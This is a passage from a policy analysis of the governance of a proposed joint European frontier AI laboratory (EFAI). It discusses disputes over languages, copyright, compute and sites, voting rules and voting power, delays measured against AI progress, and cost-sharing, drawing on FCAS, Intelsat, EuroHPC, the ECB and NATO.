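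Members have to settle part of the language question before training starts. Developers decide how much text in each language goes into the training data, and they fix a vocabulary of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes. A vocabulary built mainly from English and French breaks Finnish words into more pieces, so the same answer takes more computing time in Finnish. The vocabulary is difficult to change later. Values are easier to adjust, because developers shape most of a model's manner and its refusals in post-training. Dutch and Polish abortion laws differ sharply, so Dutch and Polish versions of the model could give different advice.

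Copyright law complicates the assembly of training data. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for automated analysis, unless the rights holder has objected. Research organisations with lawful access may copy works even if the rights holder objects, but this exception excludes organisations in which a company has decisive influence and privileged access to the results. EFAI's access to European books and newspapers could therefore depend on how much power its private funders obtain. Lawyers still dispute how far either exception covers the training of generative models.

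The seven EFAI founders all work under the same directive, but the members of a wider partnership would not. Japanese law permits much more copying for training than European law does, so a Japanese member might propose training there. But under the EU's AI Act, developers who sell a product in Europe are expected to respect rights holders' objections wherever the training took place. Personal data raises a similar difficulty, for which Abecassis and colleagues suggest federated learning, in which each country's computers train on data that stays in the country and send only the resulting changes to the model. This helps with hospital records, but members would still have to agree on which records each country must contribute.

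### Sites, computing time and Washington

Member states could disagree about where to put the headquarters, because they can't divide it among themselves as they can a budget. Abecassis and colleagues say there should be fewer core facilities than member states, because talent and chips are worth more when concentrated. In 2017, European Union governments had to choose a new home for the European Medicines Agency, which was leaving London because of Brexit. The final vote was a tie between Amsterdam and Milan, so the governments drew lots and Amsterdam won. Italy fought the decision in court until 2022. Italy and the Netherlands are now both founders of EFAI. According to Bertuzzi, the planners had not settled EFAI's location in February 2026.

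The members would next disagree about the first schedule for using the chips. If EFAI really has the equivalent of about 11,400 chips, and a pre-training run uses 8,000 of them for three months, the remaining 3,400 would give each of the seven members fewer than 500 for its own experiments and its own version of the model. Every ministry would have a reason to think its own project was the most urgent.

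More chips are coming, but other users have a claim on them. The EU is holding a competition for seven "gigafactories", large data centres for AI. Four would have 25,000 to 75,000 chips each and the three larger ones 40,000 to 100,000, according to E&E News' *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking (2026), through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, promises this capacity to researchers, public bodies and businesses, especially start-ups and small firms. The operators will also have their own interests, as the tender demands a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", quoted in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). A joint laboratory that wanted half a gigafactory for three months would compete with both the start-ups that governments had promised to help and customers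 who pay full price.

All of these chips would come from American designers (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). Abecassis and colleagues accept that dependence for now but want the partnership to use as little foreign-owned or foreign-located compute as possible. Members could avoid discussing the United States until an American cloud firm offered cheap capacity, an American fund offered to invest, or the US government asked them not to publish a model. Poland relies heavily on American troops and weapons and would probably agree quickly to such a request. French governments have argued for decades that Europe should be able to refuse.

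### One manager, several owners

Disagreement among owners can distort the decisions of the manager they employ. "Common Agency", a 1986 paper by Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston that gave economists their name for this problem, models several owners trying to influence one manager whose choices affect them all. The owners cannot observe the manager's effort directly, and each sets its own rewards without consulting the others. The paper shows that the combined rewards secure the manager's eventual choice at the lowest possible cost, but that the owners would usually have picked a different choice if they had set the rewards together. The exception is when owners acting together could have obtained the ideal choice for no more than they would have paid if they could observe effort.

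Suppose one owner wants revenue and another wants open release. The first offers the manager a reward worth 100 for meeting a sales target and, since customers will not pay for what they can download, imposes a penalty of 60 if she publishes the weights. The second offers 100 for publication and imposes a penalty of 60 for building a closed sales business. If she puts all her effort into either goal, she receives 100 and loses 60, which leaves 40. If she needs at least 50 to make up for the effort and risk, 40 is too little for her to commit fully to either goal, though she would have done so for a single owner offering 100. She may well publish last year's model, put little effort into selling this year's, and tell each owner that she has made progress.

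Several owners can give a manager weaker incentives than a single owner would, even when they all want the same thing. The economist Avinash Dixit showed this in the 1990s with a model in which luck affects results and the manager dislikes risk. If k measures how much that risk matters, a single owner gives the manager a fraction 1/(1 + k) of the value of good results, while n uncoordinated owners together give only 1/(1 + nk). With k at 0.5, one owner gives 67% and seven owners give 22%. The share falls because each owner reduces its own reward to allow for all of the manager's risk, so seven owners allow for the same risk seven times.

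The figures show only the direction of the effect. States rarely pay bonuses, and the head of a public laboratory probably cares more about budgets, reappointment and scientific reputation. Some managers also gain freedom by playing their owners off against one another. One remedy the theory suggests is for the owners to settle their differences on a board that alone controls the manager's pay and budget, and to offer the manager no separate favours. Airbus's supervisory board could have done this but failed because its members put their own companies first.

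### The AI Act talks of November 2023

European governments have already had one serious quarrel about frontier models, though it concerned regulation, not a joint product. In 2023 the European Union was finishing its AI Act, a law that mostly sorts uses of AI by risk. The Commission's draft predated ChatGPT and said almost nothing about general-purpose models. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for their developers. Spain, which held the rotating presidency of the Council, negotiated for the governments. On 24 October the negotiators broadly agreed on tiers, with the strictest duties for the most powerful models.

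About two weeks later, France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for the models themselves, and Parliament's representatives walked out of a meeting. In a joint paper that month, the three governments proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Developers would publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's abilities and limits, and would at first face no penalties for breaking the code. The governments argued that the law should regulate how people use AI rather than the underlying technology. France and Germany also had young developers to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had both lobbied against the rules.

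The two sides settled on 8 December, after more than 36 hours of talks over three days. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of its training data, though most open models need less documentation. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The law presumes such a risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The three governments kept part of their proposal, because developers can show that they comply by following a code of practice. President Macron complained a few days later that Europe would be regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France withheld its support until February 2024, when the ambassadors of all 27 states approved the text.

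France and Germany were on the same side throughout, which suggests they would not quarrel about everything. But their agreement was convenient, because each wanted room for its own firms. A joint company would mean giving up some of that room, since it would put public computing time behind a competitor to those firms. The settlement was also helped by circumstances that a company could not count on. Parliament could refuse to pass the law, European elections were due in June 2024, and no European developer yet had a model clearly above the threshold. Governments accept a limit more easily when it affects only foreigners, and the owners of a joint frontier model would be setting limits for themselves.

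### The fighter France and Germany gave up

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a closer parallel because its governments were trying to build something together. France and Germany announced it in 2017, and Spain joined in 2019. They planned a new fighter that would fly with drones and share data with other forces through a network called the combat cloud. Estimates of the total cost often reached €100 billion.

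The partners needed different aircraft. France wanted one that could deliver its nuclear weapons and operate from its next aircraft carrier. A carrier aircraft has to be light enough for the ship's catapult and strong enough for very hard landings, and these requirements affect the whole design. Germany has no aircraft carriers, and it had already ordered American F-35s to carry the American nuclear bombs stored on its territory. In February 2026, Chancellor Friedrich Merz said that Germany's forces did not currently need an aircraft with either ability.

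The manufacturers fought over who was in charge. The French company Dassault was supposed to lead the work on the fighter, but Airbus represented two of the three partner countries, Germany and Spain. Dassault complained that it was responsible for the aircraft but lacked the authority to choose suppliers and assign work. Airbus insisted on the equal partnership the governments had promised.

On 8 June 2026 Berlin and Paris abandoned their joint fighter jet project, eight years after the two companies had shaken hands on it at the Berlin air show, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce*. A German official said Merz and Macron had concluded that the companies would never agree on a joint aircraft, according to Space War's *Spain says end of joint fighter jet project 'worrying for Europe'*. Spain's defence minister, Margarita Robles, accused industry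 of putting its own interests ahead of Europe's security. Both explanations put too little blame on the governments, which were the customers. If they had wanted the same aircraft, they could have made one firm the leader and told the other to accept it or lose the contract.

Within days, Airbus and seven other companies formed "Team Gen 6" to build a largely German-led fighter instead. They asked Berlin to award contracts by the second half of 2026 (Space War, *Firms to sign partnership for new fighter jet in Berlin Thursday*). A group of Spanish firms is working alongside them (Singsit, 2026, *Airbus unveils Team Gen 6 to pursue next-gen fighter after FCAS collapse*). The companies had reason to hurry because the existing FCAS contracts run out in 2026 (Sprenger, 2026, *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech*).

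The "Airbus for AI" plan, which would build a joint enterprise out of national champions and laboratories, could face the same dispute over leadership. A pre-training run needs one team with the final say on its design. If Mistral led the run, the German partner would be in the position that Airbus refused to accept. If nobody led it, Mistral could make the same complaint as Dassault. However, adapting a finished model to the members' different purposes is far cheaper than converting a land-based fighter into a carrier aircraft.

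### What EFAI's founders want

No public evidence so far shows that the seven founders of EFAI disagree, but this is weak reassurance because the project is new and they have mainly spoken through a joint announcement. The Élysée text describes the research as "sovereign", which can mean independence from American suppliers, European ownership or simply having some local expertise. The founders can therefore all endorse the same text while understanding the word differently.

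The earlier plans show more agreement on research than on funding, leadership and location. An internal document that Bertuzzi saw in February named several research priorities: reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), agents that carry out tasks on their own, AI for robots and other machines, and models of the physical world. Le Fil IA still mentioned models of the physical world in December. The planners had not yet decided on funding, leadership or location in February, and governments are more likely to fight over those than over research priorities.

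National policies also differ in ways that could cause disputes. Germany has its own €125 million programme, Next Frontier AI (TechCentral.ie, *Germany allocates €125m to pan-European AI lab effort*, 2026). The federal innovation agency SPRIND runs it and hopes to create three frontier laboratories in Europe. Germany may see EFAI as one of several investments, while a smaller founder such as Luxembourg has less money for alternatives. The programme doesn't prove that Germany doubts EFAI, since a government can sensibly fund both a joint laboratory and some of its rivals.

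The gigafactories also divide the founders. Eighteen states have joined the agreement to buy computing time from them. w.media's *EU planning seven AI gigafactories with €30 billion investment* lists Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Poland among those states, but not Luxembourg or the Netherlands. If EFAI came to depend on that capacity, these five founders would be paying for it directly and would probably expect more say in how it is used.

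### A common model with national versions

Supporters of joint development can reasonably answer much of this by saying that members don't have to agree on everything a model is for, only on the expensive part they all need. Abecassis and colleagues would concentrate on general abilities such as reasoning and trustworthiness, and treat shared pre-training as a foundation for many uses. Tan and colleagues would leave language, culture and local services to national entities. A French ministry and a Finnish hospital could then run very different systems built on the same weights.

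How much this helps depends on the dispute.

| Dispute | What national versions would change |
|---|---|
| Business or research | Little; the members still choose what to train next |
| Open or closed weights | Little; a member that publishes its version also publishes most of the common model |
| Military use | Each member could decide for itself, but objectors would still have paid for the base |
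| Languages | Post-training helps, but the vocabulary and most of the data are common |
| Values | Most of the problem disappears |
| Copyright and data | Little; the base has one main body of training data |
| Sites | Members can run the model at home, but only a few places can host the training |
| Computing time | The problem gets worse, because each version needs its own share |
| The United States | Little; everyone depends on the same chips |

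Open weights are the hardest case because post-training a national version usually changes the common model's weights only slightly. Anyone who downloaded a Dutch version would have nearly everything the other members paid for. The members would therefore need a common rule on publishing weights, even if their versions were independent in other respects.

Abecassis and colleagues also see a benefit in disagreement. They argue that a single state can easily keep a powerful model to itself, whereas members with different interests would find it harder to agree to withhold one from everybody else. This is plausible if withholding a model requires every member's consent, but the same differences would block its release if that were the decision requiring unanimity.

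Supporters also point to the company's narrow mission, but the members could still interpret it differently. FCAS had about as narrow a mission as governments ever share, to build one fighter aircraft, yet France and Germany had different aircraft in mind. "A trustworthy European model" leaves considerably more room for misunderstanding. The founders could reduce that room by writing down, before anyone pays, who may publish the weights, which military uses are acceptable and whether American investors may buy in. Some governments might then decline to join, but they would do so before the company had bought any chips.

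## How would decisions be taken, and how slow would they be?

Even a carefully written founding agreement will leave the members with decisions to make later, such as how much to spend each year, when to start a large training run and whom to appoint as director. How long these decisions take depends partly on the voting rule, and most international bodies use some mixture of four rules.

Under unanimity, every member has a veto. Under a qualified majority, a plan passes if a fixed proportion, larger than half, supports it. The Council of the European Union, where national ministers meet, normally requires the support of at least 55% of member states, containing at least 65% of the EU's population. Members can also hold votes in proportion to what they pay, as shareholders do. The United States has about a sixth of the votes at the International Monetary Fund, and because the most important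 decisions there need 85% of the votes, it can block them alone. Governments can also delegate, by appointing a chief executive or an independent board to decide without asking them.

### Unanimity among four, seven and twenty

If each member approves a plan with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the chance that all n members approve is 0.9^n.

| Members | Chance of passing if all must approve | Chance if at least 70% of members must approve | Average number of votes before a plan passes unanimously |
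|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 95% | 1.5 |
| 7 | 48% | 97% | 2.1 |
| 20 | 12% | over 99% | 8.2 |

The last column assumes that a rejected plan is revised and returns at the next meeting with the same chance of passing. If the board meets every three months, seven members would take a little over three months from the first vote to pass the average plan, and twenty would take almost 22 months. Tan and colleagues wanted four labs rather than twenty for other reasons, but this arithmetic supports their preference.

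The calculation's weak point is its assumption that members decide independently. Governments talk before they vote, and officials usually withdraw a plan that is about to fail. If all the members reacted to the same facts in the same way, the chance of agreement would be 90% regardless of how many there were. Real cases lie between these two extremes, and France, Germany and Italy did move together in the AI Act talks. The calculation also leaves out bargaining. A member that knows its consent is required can ask for something in return, so unanimity may be faster than the table suggests but require more concessions.

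Majority voting also takes longer in practice than the rules require. Ministers in the Council often keep negotiating until nobody objects, even when they could outvote a colleague, because they will need that colleague's support on something else. The possibility of a vote still speeds up agreement, since a minister who may lose has a reason to settle.

### Votes in proportion to money

Suppose that five members, A to E, pay 30%, 30%, 20%, 15% and 5% of the budget, hold votes in the same proportions, and need 70% to pass a plan. Each can vote yes or no, which makes 32 possible patterns. Eight of these pass the plan, compared with only one if the vote had to be unanimous.

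| Members in favour | Combined share | Members whose refusal would defeat the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E | 100% | none |
| A, B, C, D | 95% | A, B |
| A, B, C, E | 85% | A, B, C |
| A, B, D, E | 80% | A, B, D |
| A, B, C | 80% | A, B, C |
| A, B, D | 75% | A, B, D |
| A, C, D, E | 70% | A, C, D, E |
| B, C, D, E | 70% | B, C, D, E |

If each member again approves with probability 0.9, a plan passes 93% of the time, compared with 59% if all five have to agree.

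The right-hand column is the basis of the Banzhaf index, which the American lawyer John Banzhaf used in the 1960s to show that some county boards had given small towns votes that could never change the result. A member is decisive when the plan passes with its support and fails without it. The index divides the number of times each member is decisive by the total for all members. A and B are each decisive six times, C and D four times each, and E twice, for a total of 22. E therefore has 2/22 of the voting power, or about 9%, but contributes 5% of the money. C and D have 18% each, although C pays a third more than D.

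Small changes to the threshold can matter more than the shares. If the founders raised it from 70% to 71%, A and B would each gain a veto, because the other four members together have only 70%. E would have no power, since no combination of the others would need its 5% to reach the threshold. Luxembourg was in this position in the Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1973. France, Germany and Italy each had four votes, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. Proposals from the Commission needed twelve votes. Every other member had an even number of votes, so Luxembourg's single vote could never change the result. Luxembourg is now one of EFAI's seven founders, and its officials have reason to run this calculation before they accept a formula.

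The index treats every pattern of votes as equally likely, so it doesn't account for alliances, or for members that matter for reasons other than their votes. At CERN, for example, each member state has one vote, whatever it pays. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members voted to build the Large Hadron Collider, but Germany and Britain held out because they wanted the host countries, France and Switzerland, to contribute more. The machine would have been hard to build without these two, which were among its largest funders. The council left the vote open until December, when it had a settlement that both could accept.

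### Why governments keep rules that serve them badly

In "The Joint-Decision Trap" (1988), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf described how governments get stuck in arrangements that few of them would choose again. One of his cases was West Germany, where from 1969 the federal government and the states jointly planned and financed tasks such as building universities. The other was the European Community, whose ministers kept subsidising farm surpluses that were hard to defend. In both, central decisions depended directly on the unanimous or nearly unanimous consent of the member governments.

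Governments in this position bargain on behalf of their own treasuries and voters. Each can reject a plan that would benefit the group but leave its own country worse off, and it risks little by refusing because the old policy normally continues. A better voting rule might solve the problem, but the same governments would have to agree to it, and those that gain most from a veto are the least willing to give it up. Germany, for example, ended the joint planning of university buildings only in 2006.

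At an AI company, the old policy that stays in place when members disagree would often be last year's budget. If the cost of a leading training run keeps more than doubling every year, a budget frozen for a year would pay for less than half the share of a leading run that it paid for the year before. A member could cause this reduction by blocking a budget increase, without having to vote for a cut.

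The founders could instead agree in advance on a rising budget that takes effect each year unless a qualified majority votes to stop it. The European Union adopted a reversed vote of this kind in 2011 for fines on euro countries that break its budget rules. But when Spain and Portugal became liable for fines in 2016, the European Commission recommended setting them at zero, so an automatic rule still depends on officials who are willing to use it.

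In the 1990s, the political scientist George Tsebelis developed a general theory of such blockages. He used the term "veto player" for anyone who must agree before a change can be made, and argued that the number of veto players matters less than how far apart their preferences are. Suppose four members want the company to spend 30%, 40%, 50% and 70% of its computing time on one large training run. If decisions must be unanimous, any existing figure between 30% and 70% is stuck, because the first member would block an increase and the last would block a decrease. Adding a fifth member that wants 60% would not change this range, but adding one that wants 90% would widen it by half. If any three of the original four could decide, only figures between 40% and 50% would be stuck.

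By this reasoning, seven governments with similar aims could act faster than three with different ones, so founders should consider which governments they admit as carefully as how many. Veto players can also include parties without a vote, such as the companies whose quarrel helped to end the French-German fighter project.

### Intelsat, where votes followed use

Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, tied votes to investment and investment to use of the satellites more systematically than almost any other joint venture of states. Eleven countries founded it under an interim agreement in August 1964. The American member, Comsat, was a private company that Congress had created. It managed the satellites and began with 61% of the investment and the votes. Important decisions needed Comsat's votes plus another 12.5 percentage points, so Comsat could block any of them but needed some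 support from other members to pass one. The agreement allowed new members to dilute the American share, though never below 50.6%.

One country's dominance helped Intelsat start quickly. Its first satellite, Early Bird, went into orbit in April 1965, less than eight months after the founding. However, this timing makes the voting rule look faster than it was, because Comsat had ordered the satellite before the other members signed.

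The other governments accepted American control only as a temporary arrangement. The permanent rules, negotiated from 1969 to 1971, took effect in 1973. Each member's investment share was regularly adjusted to match its share of the satellite traffic, and its votes on the board of governors were proportional to its investment. No member could cast more than 40% of the votes. A major decision needed either two-thirds of the votes, cast by at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, whatever their shares. The second route prevented a member with 40% from blocking a plan that almost everyone else wanted. The governments also met in an assembly where each had one vote, but it dealt with general policy and left the business to the board.

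As other countries used the satellites more, the American share fell to roughly a quarter by about 1980 and around a fifth in the 1990s. Most joint ventures find it hard to reduce a founder's power as its importance declines, but Intelsat's formula tied shares to traffic, so members didn't have to negotiate each reduction.

The arrangement came under strain when Intelsat faced serious competitors. In 1988 the private company PanAmSat launched its first satellite, and the first fibre-optic cable across the Atlantic opened. Intelsat's managers argued that they could not raise capital and respond to customers quickly enough through a treaty organisation, which eventually had more than 140 member states. Many members also had mixed interests, because they were national telephone companies that owned part of Intelsat, bought its services and controlled their countries' access to them. Competitors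 complained about this for years. In March 2000 the United States passed a law under which Intelsat could lose some of its access to the American market unless it privatised. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to an ordinary company, leaving a small treaty body to protect service to poorer and more remote countries.

Competition and American pressure probably explain Intelsat's privatisation better than its voting formula does. But Intelsat had more than twenty years to make its rules work before it faced a strong commercial rival, and an AI company would face several from the start.

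Copying the formula would also require a reliable measure of use. A company that ran its model centrally could count each country's computing time and adjust bills and votes every year, but if it released the weights, it could not measure how much people used the copies they downloaded. Even with closed weights, votes based on current use would favour members that want a cheaper service over those that want a risky new training method.

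### How EuroHPC divides its votes

EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, is a closer model in both subject and membership. Its 2021 founding regulation provided up to €3.08 billion (Warso and Keseru, 2026, *From Frameworks to Factories*). The Commission, on behalf of the EU, casts half of the governing board's votes as a single block. The participating states share the other half, and their shares depend on the subject. They have equal votes on general administration. For decisions about a particular supercomputer, their votes are proportional to their contributions to it. For the EU-funded research programme, a majority has to meet conditions on both the number of states and their populations, as in the Council.

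The Commission can therefore block any of these decisions but cannot take one without the states. If a board of this kind had seven states with equal votes, and a plan needed the Commission and at least four of them, the Commission would have 31% of the power by the Banzhaf count and each state just under 10%. No single state would have a veto, which is the main advantage over unanimity. Because votes are tied to the particular machine, a country with no money in a supercomputer has no say in buying it.

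EuroHPC is a Joint Undertaking, a type of body that the EU sets up by regulation to run a shared research programme. CFG recommends the same form for its "CERN for AI". Based on a legal analysis it commissioned, it argues that this form combines accountability with the flexibility to act "like a dynamic tech startup". EuroHPC's recent record only partly supports the claim of flexibility, because a Joint Undertaking's tasks are fixed in law. The Commission proposed a wider remit for EuroHPC on 15 July 2025, and the proposal was on the agenda of a ministers' meeting nearly five months later, on 8 and 9 December, according to the Council of the EU's *Rådets forordning om ændring af forordning (EU) 2021/1173* (2025), a preparatory note in Danish.

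The call for AI gigafactories, which depended on that wider remit, was also delayed. Mobile Europe reported that officials had planned it for early 2026. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that firms could bid from 30 July, when the Commission offered €10 billion in public money. That was a full year after the proposal. The Council can amend EuroHPC's regulation by qualified majority, so a unanimity requirement cannot explain the delay. Drafting, consultation, budgeting and preparing tender documents all take time, even without a veto.

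### Why EFAI launched eight months late

EFAI launched about eight months late, assuming that it is the initiative that France, Germany and the Commission announced in November 2025. An internal document gave late March 2026 as the launch date for that project, according to Bertuzzi (2026), in *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers*. EFAI launched on 2 December.

Even then the founders had not created the organisation. The Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) promises that the Commission will speed up approval of a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal form that the EU introduced in 2022 for digital projects shared by at least three member states. The states apply together, and the Commission sets up the consortium after a committee of national representatives gives its opinion. Telecompaper reported that work should start in the second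 quarter of 2027, twelve to fifteen months after the original launch date.

Several ordinary causes could explain the delay. In February, a month before the planned launch, the planners still had no settled funding, leader or location. The number of founding states then grew from two to seven, and each new government had to obtain approval at home. Private partners had to commit their money, and the founders had to find a legal form that could combine several governments, private money and public computing time. No public evidence establishes that disagreement among the founders caused the delay.

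The Commission was still collecting advice during the same months. Its Expert Forum on Frontier AI, which informs the wider Frontier AI Initiative, first met in April, after the laboratory should already have opened. A July 2026 entry in the OECD's AI Policy Navigator describes the initiative as a mechanism for coordinating research and investment across Europe. Perhaps the planners were still working out how a single laboratory would fit into it. Unfinished preparation is a simpler explanation for the delay than a quarrel, but the two are hard to tell apart from outside, since a project can lack a location either because nobody has studied the options or because two governments both want it.

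A single government can move faster, at least in its plans. SPRIND, the German innovation agency, planned to begin funding ten AI teams in July 2026 and to give them 24 months of computing time, according to its *Next Frontier AI*. But SPRIND was running a competition for companies, which is much simpler than founding an international laboratory.

Choosing an EDIC also settles part of how EFAI will take decisions. The law gives an assembly of members the power to adopt the budget and appoint the director, and requires the member states together to hold a majority of the votes. The private funders therefore cannot outvote the governments, even though most of the money announced so far comes from private funders. The Commission attends without a vote, but it can veto decisions about activities that an EU programme helps fund. The statutes still have to set how the seven founders share their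 votes and which decisions require all seven to agree.

### Delay measured against the pace of AI

METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that time horizons on its tasks, which are largely software work, are doubling about every 3.6 months.

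At that rate, time horizons double every 3.6 months and grow about tenfold in a year. They would have grown nearly fivefold during EFAI's eight-month delay, and if the trend holds, they will grow ten- to eighteenfold between the original launch date and the start of work. For the imaginary board that meets every three months, time horizons would nearly double during the average wait for a unanimous decision with seven members, and grow more than sixtyfold with twenty.

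The commercial damage is smaller than these figures imply. A model that can complete software tasks ten times as long is not ten times as valuable to a hospital or a ministry. A laboratory that opens late can also build on everything other developers have published in the meantime.

The financial effect is smaller but harder to avoid. CFG estimates that the cost of developing a frontier model grows by a factor of 3.5 a year, while the projections that Abecassis and colleagues used imply a factor of about 2.4. At those rates, the cost would rise by a factor of 1.8 to 2.3 over eight months. EFAI's funders have pledged fixed sums for five years, so a late start reduces what the money can achieve relative to competitors.

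How much this matters depends on what EFAI is for. The Élysée describes projects "too long-term for private venture capital alone" and research that goes beyond large language models. Losing eight months would be a modest setback for a laboratory looking for a new method over five years, but it could ruin a company trying to sell a competitive model.

European officials have heard the same warning from their own advisers. The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026) reports that the more than 100 experts who contributed to the Expert Forum's findings cautioned that the next one to two years could be decisive. If that period began with the forum's meeting in April 2026, at least a year of it will have passed before EFAI starts work. The experts also wanted frontier AI to become a political priority, but ministers may want to approve more decisions themselves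 when they treat a project as a priority.

### What managers could decide alone

Supporters of a joint company can answer that governments need not take most of these decisions. The states would set a budget and a few limits, and professional managers would decide the rest. CFG urges EFAI to move away from consensus at every level, from the board to the smaller committees, and to include technical people alongside politicians on these bodies. Airbus did better when its governments left decisions about the aircraft to Béteille than under the paired chiefs of EADS.

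The European Central Bank (ECB) is the strongest evidence that states can delegate something important, and it responded to the pandemic much faster than the EU's governments did. Its Governing Council approved €750 billion of bond purchases at an emergency meeting on the evening of 18 March 2020. The governments then negotiated a recovery fund of the same size. They took four months to agree, finishing on 21 July after a summit that lasted more than four days, and the first money went out in August 2021, once every member state had ratified the borrowing. Their decision was harder, because they were borrowing together on a new scale and deciding which countries would receive grants, whereas the ECB was buying assets under powers it already had.

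An AI company's managers would find it harder to get the same freedom. The ECB has one main objective, stable prices, and publishes figures that show whether it is meeting that objective. It also earns its own income, so it never has to ask finance ministers for a budget. The director of a joint AI company would have several objectives and would have to ask for more money whenever the cost of training rose. Technical decisions can also unexpectedly become political. For example, a culture ministry might object to the choice of training data because its country's language was left out.

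Clear thresholds for what the director can approve alone would speed up decisions. The plan for EFAI provides 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, and the Élysée confirms the annual figure. A training run on 8,000 chips for three months uses about 17.5 million GPU-hours. If the statutes allowed the director to commit up to 20 million hours to one project, that run could start without a vote, and the members would discuss only projects above that limit. The members could also fix the whole five-year allocation at the outset. The director would then be fairly independent until about the fourth year, when everyone would begin to think about renewal.

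Governments seldom give up the power to appoint the people in charge. Even at the ECB, which may not take instructions from any government, the leaders of the euro countries choose the executive board by a reinforced qualified majority (Council of the EU, *Appointment of the European Central Bank executive board*, 2026). Governments also keep control over their contributions. The EU's seven-year budget still needs the agreement of all 27 states, as do the admission of a new member, the location of an EU institution and changes to the treaties. At Airbus, France and Germany kept their special rights over defence work.

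Most of these decisions are rare, and a company can survive taking them slowly if the founders settle the first set before it opens. The exceptions are extra money for an unexpectedly promising training run and, if members insist on a veto, the release of a finished model. Both decisions would come up at short notice, when a delay of a few months would do the most harm. Founders who want to keep control of them could at least agree on a deadline, after which the director's proposal takes effect unless enough members have voted against it.

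## Who pays, and who gets the work?

Governments keep control over their contributions, so a member can always pay less than the others expected. In December 2007 the US Congress gave the ITER fusion project about $11 million for the coming year, although the administration had asked for $160 million. The other six members had no way to collect the difference. A member can also pay in full but demand that the money come back as contracts for its own firms. The two problems are connected because governments often promise one another contracts in exchange for paying.

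### Why large members carry small ones

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked why the larger members of NATO spent a greater share of their national income on defence than the smaller ones. They doubted that larger countries were just more generous. Deterrence is a public good because protecting one more ally costs the others very little, and they can hardly leave it unprotected. Each government therefore buys defence only up to the point where another unit would cost more than it is worth to that country alone. In their example, Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it wants for itself. This gives Little Atlantis more protection than it would have bought alone, so it buys none.

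The budget of a joint AI company works in the same way if every country can use the finished model. Suppose four members value a total budget of Q at 4, 3, 2 and 1 times ln Q, and each unit costs 1. Because ln is the natural logarithm, each extra unit adds less value than the one before. The next unit is worth about v/Q to a member with weight v, so a member acting alone stops paying when Q reaches v. The largest member pays 4. The other three pay nothing, because another unit is then worth only 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4 to them, respectively. But the next unit is worth about 10/Q to the whole group, so the group gains from adding to the budget until Q reaches 10.

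| Value to the member | Net benefit if only the largest pays (Q = 4) | Net benefit if they pay 4, 3, 2 and 1 (Q = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 ln Q | 1.5 | 5.2 |
| 3 ln Q | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| 2 ln Q | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| ln Q | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Total | 9.9 | 13.0 |

The larger budget raises the total benefit by about a third, but the three smaller members end up slightly worse off than when they paid nothing. They would have a selfish reason to refuse, even though each would pay exactly in proportion to its benefit. A discount of about 9% would be enough to persuade them. The largest member would then pay about 4.5 instead of 4 and still do much better than it did alone.

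Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on NATO's figures for 1964, when the United States spent 9.0% of its national product on defence, West Germany 5.5%, Denmark 3.3% and Luxembourg 1.7%. Across the 14 members with armed forces, the rank correlation between economic size and the share spent was 0.49, which is statistically significant but far from perfect. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7%, partly because it was fighting an independence movement in Angola. Hartley points out in *The Economics of Smart Defense* that the United States pays to defend its own mainland and the Pacific as well as Europe. The data are therefore consistent with the theory but don't rule out other explanations.

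The theory allows for an exception in times of great danger. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew, although it could have left more of the fighting to them. European governments that saw their dependence on foreign AI as an emergency might also pay without calculating very carefully, but their alarm may fade within two or three annual budgets.

### Shutting out those who do not pay

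A company that keeps its weights closed can refuse service to a country that hasn't paid, which a military alliance cannot do. Hartley compares such arrangements to golf and swimming clubs, whose members share facilities that few could afford alone. In the example above, the second member would now get a net benefit of 3.9 inside the club and nothing outside it, so it would pay its 3. In practice, it could buy an American model or download a free one instead, so the company could charge only for what its own model adds to these.

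The threat also has to be believable. Once the model exists, the only added expense of serving another country is computing time, so the members will be tempted to admit latecomers cheaply. Governments that expect this will wait to join. The founders could charge latecomers an entry fee that covers a share of past training costs. They should also set the payments in the same agreement that grants access. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that alliance treaties usually postpone dividing the costs until the large members have already given up their best bargaining tool, the threat to leave a small country undefended.

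Publishing the weights removes this threat. If the second member stops paying and the others carry on, the budget falls from 10 to 7. The member loses about 1.1 through the weaker model but saves 3, and the others can make the same calculation. An open EFAI would face this problem from the start, since the other twenty EU states could download the models the seven founders had paid for. EFAI could delay publication by several months and give its members early access, but they would then be paying only for the head start.

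Countries also pay more when their spending brings them benefits that their partners do not share. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that an alliance whose members distrust one another may therefore have larger forces, because each is also arming for its own purposes. In a joint company, jobs, contracts and trained engineers are private benefits of this kind. A finance minister who would not pay €300 million for a model that everyone can use may well pay it if €250 million returns as salaries and orders at home. This is the best economic argument for fair return, the rule that a country's firms receive contracts in proportion to what its government pays. The rule makes governments more willing to contribute, although each euro buys less.

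### How fair return raises the bill

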